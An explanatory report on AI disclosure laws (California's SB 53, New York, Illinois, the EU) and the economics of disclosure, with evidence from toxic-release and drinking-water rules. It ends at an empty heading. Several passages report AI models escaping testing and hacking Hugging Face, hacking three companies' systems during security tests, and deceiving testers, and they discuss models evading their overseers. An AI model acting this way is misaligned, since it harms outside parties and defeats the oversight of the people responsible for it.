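# How disclosure rules change the incentives of governments, AI developers and their employees

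## What is a disclosure regime, and what must AI developers disclose today?

A disclosure regime is a set of rules or commitments that specify who must reveal what, to whom and when, and the penalty for staying silent or making false statements. Such regimes require listed companies to publish audited accounts and food makers to print ingredients on the packet. Since January 2026, California has had one for the companies that build the most capable AI models, and other governments have written similar rules. Unlike a product standard, a disclosure rule lets the manufacturer decide what to build, but it changes how many other people know about that decision. The law firm Akerman likens Illinois's AI law to US securities law because the state gets no power to rule on which models are good or bad, and the public and other readers of the disclosures make that judgement instead.

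The drafters of a disclosure regime make five choices. The first is who must disclose, usually set by a size threshold. The second is what they must reveal, such as a plan, test results or an accident. The third is who receives the information. Companies might publish it on a website, where customers, journalists and rivals can all read it, or file it confidentially with a regulator. A regime can also give an auditor access to a company's records or require the company to inform its own staff. The fourth choice is when to disclose, which might be before a product goes on sale, on a fixed schedule or within hours of an event. The fifth is the penalty, which under a voluntary pledge may be only embarrassment. These choices depend on one another. For example, a large fine does little if the duty is worded too loosely for a prosecutor to prove a breach.

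### Incentives, and whose they are

An incentive is what somebody stands to gain or lose by an action. Companies can gain or lose money, reputation and a lead over rivals, and they also want to avoid lawsuits and delay. Politicians care about votes and blame, and engineers care about salary, shares, the respect of colleagues and a clear conscience. A disclosure rule changes incentives whenever it affects one of these, intentionally or not. For example, a fine for breaking a published promise makes the promise more believable, but it also makes precise promises riskier to make, and this second effect may outweigh the first.

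The three parties that matter most here are AI developers, governments and the developers' employees, and none of them is a single actor. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, includes managers, investors, product teams and safety researchers, who may want different things from the same document. Companies also change their positions. OpenAI opposed California's law, then asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Companies also differ from one another in their lobbying. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes fierce lobbying by technology companies over the Illinois bill and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI stood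 apart from it.

"Government" likewise covers legislators who write a rule, an attorney general who may or may not enforce it, an agency that has to read the filings, and a federal administration that strongly opposes any state laws regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Among employees, some hold shares whose value depends on the next release, and some have the job of finding reasons to delay it. People also move between the three groups. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) on how to put California's law into practice, lists where its contributors went next: one to the state office that receives developers' reports, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

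### What outsiders cannot see

Developers know a good deal about their models that nobody can learn by using them. They know what data went into training, which dangerous abilities they tested for and how thoroughly, what went wrong in versions they never released, and how well they protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Economists call this gap asymmetric information. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, naming data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release and effects after release.

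Outsiders can narrow the gap somewhat by probing released models, and they sometimes find problems. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that outside researchers identified further incidents allegedly linked to OpenAI's agents after the company announced the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. The gap is much wider for internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, because customers cannot test the model and may not know it exists. In the same year, Anthropic reported that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Outsiders would struggle to reconstruct such an event without the developer's help.

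### From pledges to statute

For some years, developers filled part of this gap voluntarily. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks, which are plans for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Several also released new models with system cards, which are reports describing a model's tests, abilities and safeguards. No authority could penalise a company for publishing late, publishing little or ignoring its own plan.

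Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in September 2024. He then asked three academics and policy experts, Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, to lead a study of what guardrails the state should adopt. (Cuéllar, a contributor to *Trust but Verify*, later moved to Anthropic.) The group's final report (Bommasani et al.), published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. It set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that companies should publish information about their systems to standards that policymakers set, and others should be able to check it. The main instruments it proposed were whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and public information-sharing, along with a system for reporting harms that appear after release.

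The Legislature adopted much of this. The preamble of SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, repeats some of the principles almost word for word, including the hope that policymakers can "align incentives to simultaneously protect consumers, leverage industry expertise" and recognise good practice. It also gives a reason for no longer relying on pledges. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The act omits the safe harbour that the report recommended for third-party evaluators, meaning legal protection for outsiders who test models.

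Ziosi says the law is meant to escape an "evidence dilemma". A government that regulates early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed. Compulsory disclosure is supposed to produce the evidence for later, firmer rules. On that view, even a law that changed no company's conduct would have some value, provided the filings were true and somebody competent read them.

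### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about four months to reach that number. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The accounting firm KPMG judges in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) that only a few companies may qualify today but that the number could grow quickly by 2030.

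Neither threshold measures danger. A well-funded newcomer with a very capable model but no sales yet would escape the heavier duties, as would a company that trained an equally capable model with less computing power. Bommasani and colleagues had called such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and had advised the state to be ready to change what it measures as well as the cutoff. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes.

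The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The regime does not cover fraud, bias, addiction or ordinary commercial harm.

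A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, which the act calls a frontier AI framework. It must describe how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. It must also describe how the company manages risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

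The developer must also comply with its framework. This is the act's biggest departure from the voluntary period, because a company that breaks its own published framework now breaks the law. But the act sets no minimum level of safety for the framework. It requires the company to describe its approach to each topic, and the company chooses the approach. A developer with a strict and specific framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework.

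Whenever a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need only give the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact them. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third parties took part. Developers can instead publish a system card that contains the same information. The requirement applies only when a model is deployed, which the act defines as making it available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model it keeps inside the company, however capable the model is.

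Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can set another "reasonable schedule" just by notifying the office in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymised and aggregated information about the incident reports each year, but the act has no such provision for the internal-use summaries.

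Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they explain the kind of redaction and keep the original for five years. The act also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the act's definition of these incidents did not cover the OpenAI hack. The act also forbids retaliation against safety staff who raise concerns.

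The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can incur one, and far less for the leading developers. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish the basic report, disclose incidents and tell the truth, but they can't be fined under this clause if they don't.

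Enforcement so far has mostly consisted of public scrutiny. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Later that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta told an interviewer that his office was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). As of early December 2026, Bonta appears to have brought no penalty case under the act. The governor's proposal of 18 November would go well beyond disclosure, adding baseline safety standards, compulsory third-party oversight and an emergency power to shut systems down (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*), but it is not law.

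### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Two more states have copied the structure of California's law so closely that GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) calls the three laws an apparently coordinated set. John Bailey, who compares the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. His support is notable because the institute generally favors free markets.

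The legislature's version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was tougher than the final law. It included an audit requirement that was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and in March 2026 signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53, reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

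New York's remaining requirements are stricter than California's in some ways. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. It also lets a developer change the schedule of its internal-use summaries only if the state office agrees. A large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, and a private company's statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

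Illinois kept the audit requirement that New York dropped. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must, from 2028, hire an independent third party every year to examine whether it has complied with the act's framework and publication duties. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. This verification is limited, since the auditor checks the company against its own plan and the statute and does not certify that the model is safe.

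The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027. The transparency reports start then because the act sets no later date for them, but the framework and the audit start in January 2028. For a year, Illinois will require summaries of assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require. In practice, the same companies already have a framework because California requires one.

The European Union has a binding regulation and a voluntary code. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and additional duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. The computing threshold for the additional duties is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American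 figure, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out, so the EU's rules cover more models. Most of the information disclosed under the European rules goes to a regulator. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter send their full framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only where that would help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

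| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission's power to fine from 2 August 2026 |
| Main threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500m revenue | Same | Same | More than 10²⁵ operations; no revenue threshold |
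| To the public | Safety framework; transparency report for each release | Same | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries of framework and model reports, where needed |
| To the government | Internal-use risk summaries, every three months by default | Same, plus ownership statement | Same as New York | Full framework and model reports |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
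| Outside check | Company describes its own use of third parties | Same | Annual independent audit | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; state office for disclosure statements | Attorney General | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum main penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
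| Position in December 2026 | In force; no known penalty case | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | In force; fines possible under the Act's timetable |

The gap is widest in the penalty row. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $300 million in Europe and $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) also rules out private lawsuits over breaches of the RAISE Act, so only the state can enforce it. The state laws may still affect American developers' daily work more than the European rules do, because they make more of the developers' documents public.

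### No general federal duty

No US federal law places a general duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. In September 2026, Merken and Scarcella set out what existing law does cover. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. Finding dangerous behaviour does not trigger these laws unless there is also, for example, a loss to investors, a leak of personal data or a deceptive claim. Otherwise, a developer that finds a model deceiving its testers may not have to tell any federal authority.

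Nothing enacted since then has changed this. In October, when a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell was under debate, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that any federal statute should override the state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft would do so for three years, but it had been neither introduced nor enacted by December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Each of the three state laws lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule once the state has designated one, but Congress has not yet created a general reporting rule for AI that a state could designate.

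## Why would having to disclose something change behaviour?

US federal law does not require AI developers to disclose most of the dangers they find, but they may still choose to do so. In 1981, two economists worked out when a company would disclose voluntarily. Much later work explains why their answer, which suggests that compulsory disclosure is almost unnecessary, fails in practice, and how companies respond when disclosure is compulsory.

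### Why silence looks like bad news

In an invented example, ten AI developers sell to the same customers, who will pay more for a safer model. Their safety quality runs from 1 to 10, with one developer at each level. Each knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost, and none can lie. While all of them stay silent, customers assume the average, 5.5. Developers 6 to 10 are safer than that and could charge more by proving it, so they publish their quality. Customers then know that the silent developers are between 1 and 5 and lower their assumption to 3, which prompts developers 4 and 5 to publish too.

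| Developers still silent | What customers assume about them | Who then discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. It can happen all at once, because customers who can follow the reasoning will immediately treat any silent company as if it were the worst.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that the result does not depend on competition. The seller in the model is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, and so has a strong incentive to mislead. He offers a box that can hold up to 100 apples, and may describe the contents vaguely but not falsely. If the label promises at least six apples, a careful buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would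 have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman therefore does best by revealing everything. Milgrom suggests that the model could also describe a regulated company dealing with its regulator.

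On these assumptions, a government needs only to ban lying. Grossman distinguishes laws against fraud from laws that oblige a seller to disclose, and SB 53 contains both, since it bans false statements and requires publication. If unravelling worked fully, the ban would be enough, so the case for requiring publication depends on the ways unravelling fails.

Grossman's model covers only claims that a third party can easily check, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world does not qualify, because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. Similarly, an AI developer can prove that it ran a certain test and got a certain score, but it would struggle to prove that its safeguards are adequate. Grossman's solution for qualities that are hard to describe is a warranty, in which the seller promises to pay if the product breaks down. Buyers then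 become suspicious of any seller who offers less than full cover. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be to accept liability for the harm its models cause.

Milgrom's result also changes when the buyer can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports only the most favourable items, up to the number the buyer can take in. A sceptical buyer can still assume that everything missing is no better than the worst item shown. But for this to work, the buyer has to know how many items there were, and a reader of a system card often cannot tell how many tests the developer ran.

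### Where unravelling stops

Disclosure usually costs something, so some companies do better by staying silent. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show this with a model in which companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and proving it costs c. A company at the threshold for disclosing, T, does equally well by disclosing, which brings in T minus c, or by staying silent, which brings in the average quality of the companies below it, T/2. So T = 2c. If proof costs 0.1, the bottom fifth of companies stay silent, and if it costs 0.5 or more, no company discloses. The cost may be an auditor's fee or the value of what rivals learn from the document. Smith uses costs of this kind to explain why companies redact contracts that they have to file with US securities regulators. The managers know what the contracts contain, so a lack of information can't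 explain the redactions.

A company may also be silent because it has nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this possibility to explain why managers withhold facts that would be of no use to a competitor. Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that disclosure is free. Only half of the companies have tested their products and know their quality, and the other half cannot prove that they have not tested. Call T the quality below which an informed company keeps quiet. Two groups are then silent:

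- the untested companies, which make up 1/2 of the total and have an average quality of 1/2
- the informed companies below T, which make up T/2 of the total and have an average quality of T/2

The average quality of all the silent companies is

(1/2 × 1/2 + T/2 × T/2) ÷ (1/2 + T/2) = (1 + T²) ÷ (2 + 2T).

An informed company exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way, so T equals this average. Multiplying out gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

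About two in five of the informed companies therefore say nothing. Buyers cannot tell them apart from the untested companies, so they assume a quality of 0.41 for both. This estimate is right for the silent companies as a whole, but it is too high for the informed ones, whose true average is about 0.21, and too low for the untested ones, whose average is 0.5.

Fewer companies can hide this way as testing becomes more common. If nine companies in ten know their quality, the same calculation puts the threshold at 0.24. A rule could therefore achieve a good deal just by making companies state whether they ran a particular test, even if they could keep the result private. Once customers know that a silent company has a result, unravelling can start again.

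These models all assume that people draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, using a laboratory game in which one player chose whether to reveal private information and a second player then responded. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the second players were not sceptical enough when information was withheld, unless they had received repeated feedback. The informed players predicted this accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the second players to respond.

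Misreading of this kind would stop the unravelling among the ten developers. If customers always credit a silent developer with a 4, developers 1 to 3 will never disclose, and customers will overrate them by two points on average. A laboratory game cannot show how badly a bank or an insurer would misread a developer's silence. But the finding about feedback is worrying for catastrophic risk, because the harm is rare and a customer who wrongly trusts a silent developer may not find out for years.

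### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A company that must publish bad news can still avoid learning it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this problem with a model in which companies decide whether to pay for information about their own products.

Suppose each company sells one product. Half of the products are safe and worth $100 to a buyer, and half are risky and worth $40. No company knows which kind it has until it runs a test. The test costs $10 for half of the companies and $30 for the rest.

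If disclosure is voluntary, the companies with cheap tests run them, publish good results and hide bad ones. A silent company's product is worth $70 on average if the company hasn't tested it, and $40 if the company has tested it and found a risk. There are two untested companies for each one hiding a risk, so buyers pay $60 for a silent company's product. A test has an even chance of raising the price from $60 to $100 and otherwise changes nothing, so it is worth $20 to the company, which is enough to pay for the cheap test but not the expensive one.

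Now suppose that companies must publish whatever they find. Buyers assume that a company that publishes nothing has not tested, and pay $70. A test is equally likely to raise or lower the price by $30, so on average it gains the company nothing, and no company pays for one. Buyers therefore see no results, whereas under the voluntary rule they saw good results from a quarter of the companies.

The example exaggerates the effect. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, companies adjust their prices and sales to the test result, so testing still has some value under compulsory disclosure, though always less than under voluntary disclosure. Either rule may be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers the bad news that companies would otherwise hide, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and therefore more good news. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition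 that determines which benefit is larger.

Polinsky and Shavell's result also depends on the state being able to catch companies that hide test results. They assume it can, because it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. Buyers can then infer that a company that stays silent under compulsory disclosure has not tested its product. If enforcement is weak, a silent company may be hiding results, and the incentives move back towards those of the voluntary rule.

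A government could avoid the problem by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure, but regulators rarely know enough to specify every test that matters. Polinsky and Shavell's example is a US rule that makes bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. SB 53 largely leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm its product causes even if it was careful, would also remove the difference between the two rules. Buyers who expect full compensation do not care how risky the product is, so a bad test result does not reduce the company's sales. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care pays nothing, so the incentive to avoid testing remains.

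But less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on acquiring information, and that sellers should have to disclose. In the example above, companies under the voluntary rule wasted money on tests that made no product safer and left the average price across all companies at $70.

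The incentive to test depends on whether anybody can act on the result. Suppose a company can repair a risky product for $20. Under the compulsory rule, it now ends up with either $100 or $80 if it tests and $70 if it does not, so the test is worth $20 again. On this reasoning, a developer gains most from not testing when it expects to find a problem that it cannot fix cheaply, or one that customers would not pay it to fix.

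Developers watch a model through months of training, so they also have suspicions before they run any formal test. This somewhat weakens the argument for compulsory disclosure. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that a duty to disclose leads to the ideal amount of investigation when buyer and seller start out equally informed, but not when the seller already knows more.

### Effort moves to what people can see

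Disclosure can also change how a company divides its effort among tasks. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, gives the standard account. It describes a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't measure. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary that doesn't depend on results.

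Their model concerns pay, but a published score can have a similar effect if customers, investors or journalists reward it. A safety team can raise its score on a well-known test of whether an AI model helps with weapons by using weeks it could have spent looking for failures nobody had thought of, and readers will see only the higher score. This shift in effort is not inevitable. If work on the measured task makes the other work easier, for instance because both use the same testing software, a reward for one will increase both.

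Andrea Prat described a different danger in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), which compares observing an expert's actions with observing their results. Prat's expert wants to look able but does not know their own ability. Suppose reviewers decide whether AI models are ready for release, and 80% of models are. Half of the reviewers are excellent and always right, and the other half are mediocre and right three times in four. If all of them follow their own judgement, an excellent reviewer rejects 20 models in 100 and a mediocre one rejects 35. An outsider who sees only the decisions will therefore think less of a reviewer who rejects a model.

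Reviewers who care about their reputation will then approve everything, even when they have found a reason not to. In this example 64% of the rejections would have been correct, so the company loses useful warnings. The outsider also learns nothing about the reviewers' ability, because they all make the same decision. If the outsider later learns whether each model was ready, reviewers protect their reputation best by following their own judgement, because only mediocre reviewers are ever wrong. Prat does not conclude that secrecy is generally better, and finds that information about actions and information about results can reinforce each other. For AI, a law can make procedures public straight away, but the results that matter most, catastrophes and near misses, are rare and may come late.

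### Whether anybody acts on the information

Often nobody is ready to reward a good disclosure or punish a bad one. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen American and international disclosure policies and concluded that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive, because the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it.

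The three directed a research group at Harvard, the Transparency Policy Project, which describes a successful policy as an "action cycle". People receive new facts and change what they buy, how they vote or where they work. The disclosing organisations notice and change their own conduct to win those people back. The cycle fails if people never see the information, cannot understand it or have no alternative to switch to. It also fails if the organisation does not notice that they have switched, or does not care. A review of the book in The American Prospect lists conditions for success, including that a lack of information contributes substantially to the risk, that people can agree on how to measure performance, and that users are willing and able to make better choices.

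Frontier AI meets the first of these conditions better than the others. Developers know things that outsiders do not, but there is no agreed unit of catastrophic risk to print on a label. Customers also have less reason to pay for safety than the buyers in the models above, who pay more because they would suffer the harm themselves. If an AI system helps somebody build a biological weapon, the victims will mostly be people who had no part in the purchase. A customer who switches to a safer developer bears all the expense and inconvenience of switching but gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Investors, insurers, legislators and the developers' own staff may have stronger reasons to act than ordinary users do.

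Mary Graham, who co-wrote the book, applied its lessons to AI in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, after seven companies made voluntary transparency commitments to President Biden. She warns that disclosure rules are political compromises, which companies can shape to suit themselves, and that the rules may take years or decades to make products safer. The US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first provide standardised reports, and they left out railroads and banks. They improved because investors found the data useful, because accountants, auditors and rating agencies came to depend on it, and because successive crises led Congress to strengthen the rules. On this view, a weak first law may be worth having if it gives people an interest in improving it.

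Having to disclose something sometimes changes a company's conduct even when the people who read the disclosure do nothing. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) reviewed the psychological research in *Disclosure* and found that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive it but a significant effect on those who provide it. They call this the "telltale heart effect", after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he is convinced the police can hear his victim's heart. One of their examples is a US rule that requires employers to tell staff about hazardous chemicals but doesn't ban any of them. The rule appears to have influenced employers' decisions more than employees', and to have had a greater effect where a union could interpret the information and act on it.

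Disclosure can also make behaviour worse. Loewenstein and colleagues, who describe themselves as strong supporters of disclosure, discuss "moral licensing", in which people who have admitted to a conflict of interest feel free to act on it. A doctor who has told a patient about a referral fee may push the referral harder, feeling that the patient has had fair warning. A developer that has published a frank account of a model's dangers could likewise feel freer to release it.

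## What have public disclosure rules done to companies in other industries?

A company might respond to a disclosure rule by acting more safely, testing less or making its paperwork look better. It is hard to tell which, because pollution and accidents rise and fall for many reasons, and a fall after a new rule proves little without an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The stronger studies therefore compare companies under the rule with similar companies that it did not cover, or covered more lightly, and measure how much the difference between the two groups changed after the rule began.

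### Toxic chemicals

The US Toxics Release Inventory is probably the most admired disclosure rule, and one of the hardest to judge. Under a 1986 law, manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees must report their releases of listed chemicals if they handle more than a set amount. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts the figures in a public database. The law doesn't limit releases, but reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, according to *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005).

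Nobody had tracked these releases before 1987, so researchers cannot compare the fall with an earlier trend. Many looked at share prices instead. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the EPA first published the figures. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. Konar and Cohen's *Information As Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most that day went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. The losses seem to have pushed these companies to pollute less, but they may instead have cut more because they had the most pollution that was cheap to cut.

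Bui found a statistical flaw in the share-price studies, which treated each company's loss as separate evidence. The EPA releases every company's figures on the same day, so if a hundred companies' shares fall together, one piece of unrelated news may explain all the losses. When Bui corrected for this among petroleum companies, the losses were no longer statistically significant.

Bui studied oil refineries and concluded that much of the fall in their toxic releases was a by-product of ordinary regulation. Refineries' toxic air releases moved closely with their emissions of ordinary pollutants such as sulphur oxides, which conventional regulations do limit, and fell as refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants. Refineries in states with specific targets for cutting toxic releases also polluted less per unit of output than refineries elsewhere. Bui concluded that disclosure may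 have contributed too, most probably because state and local governments used the figures to write stricter rules.

Some of the reported fall may not have happened, since plants supply their own figures. de Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from EPA pollution monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the readings. They also examined the first digits of the reported quantities. In many real-world data sets, about 30% of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. The monitor readings followed a similar pattern, but the plants' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that plants were not reporting accurate estimates. A later test of the same kind found no sign of widespread manipulation across the inventory, so the problem may be confined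 to certain chemicals.

Mark Cohen, who co-wrote the study of share prices and emissions, later argued in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001) that nobody could repeat the inventory's success in another programme without knowing why companies had responded. He also described ways a company can improve its figures without reducing pollution, such as turning a dirty subsidiary into an outside supplier, whose releases no longer count as the company's.

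### Drinking water

Researchers have better evidence about tap water, because suppliers had to report violations of health standards long before they had to tell their customers. A 1996 law required US community water systems to issue annual reports on water quality, starting with 1998. Each report must list any violations of the legal standards. Systems serving at least 10,000 people have to mail it to customers, while smaller ones only have to make it available locally.

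Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used this difference in *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008) to study 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Having to mail their reports led the large systems to cut their total violations by 30 to 44%. These systems had previously averaged about one violation every two years, so each avoided, on average, one violation every four and a half to seven years. *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, the pair's summary of the work, puts the fall in the more serious health violations at 40 to 57%.

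Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, later repeated the exercise for more than 46,000 water systems across the country. They found that disclosure reduced health-based violations by about 33% for at least four years. But the national data did not clearly support the earlier finding about posting reports to customers. Suppliers seem to have responded to the disclosure requirement itself, and how the report reached customers made little reliable difference.

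The researchers also changed their minds about why disclosure worked. Customers could hardly punish a supplier by going elsewhere, because almost every supplier is a local monopoly and people drink only a tiny fraction of the water they buy. Bennear and Olmstead had therefore thought that suppliers feared political pressure. They doubted that suppliers learned anything from compiling the reports, because suppliers already sent the same information to the state. But if political pressure were the reason, the effect should have varied with customers' politics or demographics, and in the national data it did not. Baker and colleagues now think that learning and better internal procedures may be the most likely explanation, although they could not test this directly.

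The researchers tested whether water suppliers had improved one figure at the expense of another. Disinfectant kills microbes, but it reacts with other substances in the water to form chemicals that may cause cancer. People tend to worry more about microbes, so a supplier could have pleased its customers by adding more disinfectant. The researchers found no evidence that suppliers had done this.

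The national estimate has weaknesses. Every community system had to produce a report, so there was no exempt group to compare them with, and the overall figure relies heavily on the timing of the change. Auditors found that states correctly reported only 76% of health-based violations to the EPA. Earlier research also found that some water systems sampled strategically to avoid a violation. For example, where a rule limits the share of contaminated samples, a supplier can take more samples from clean taps. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because the records were on paper.

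### Fines in the local newspaper

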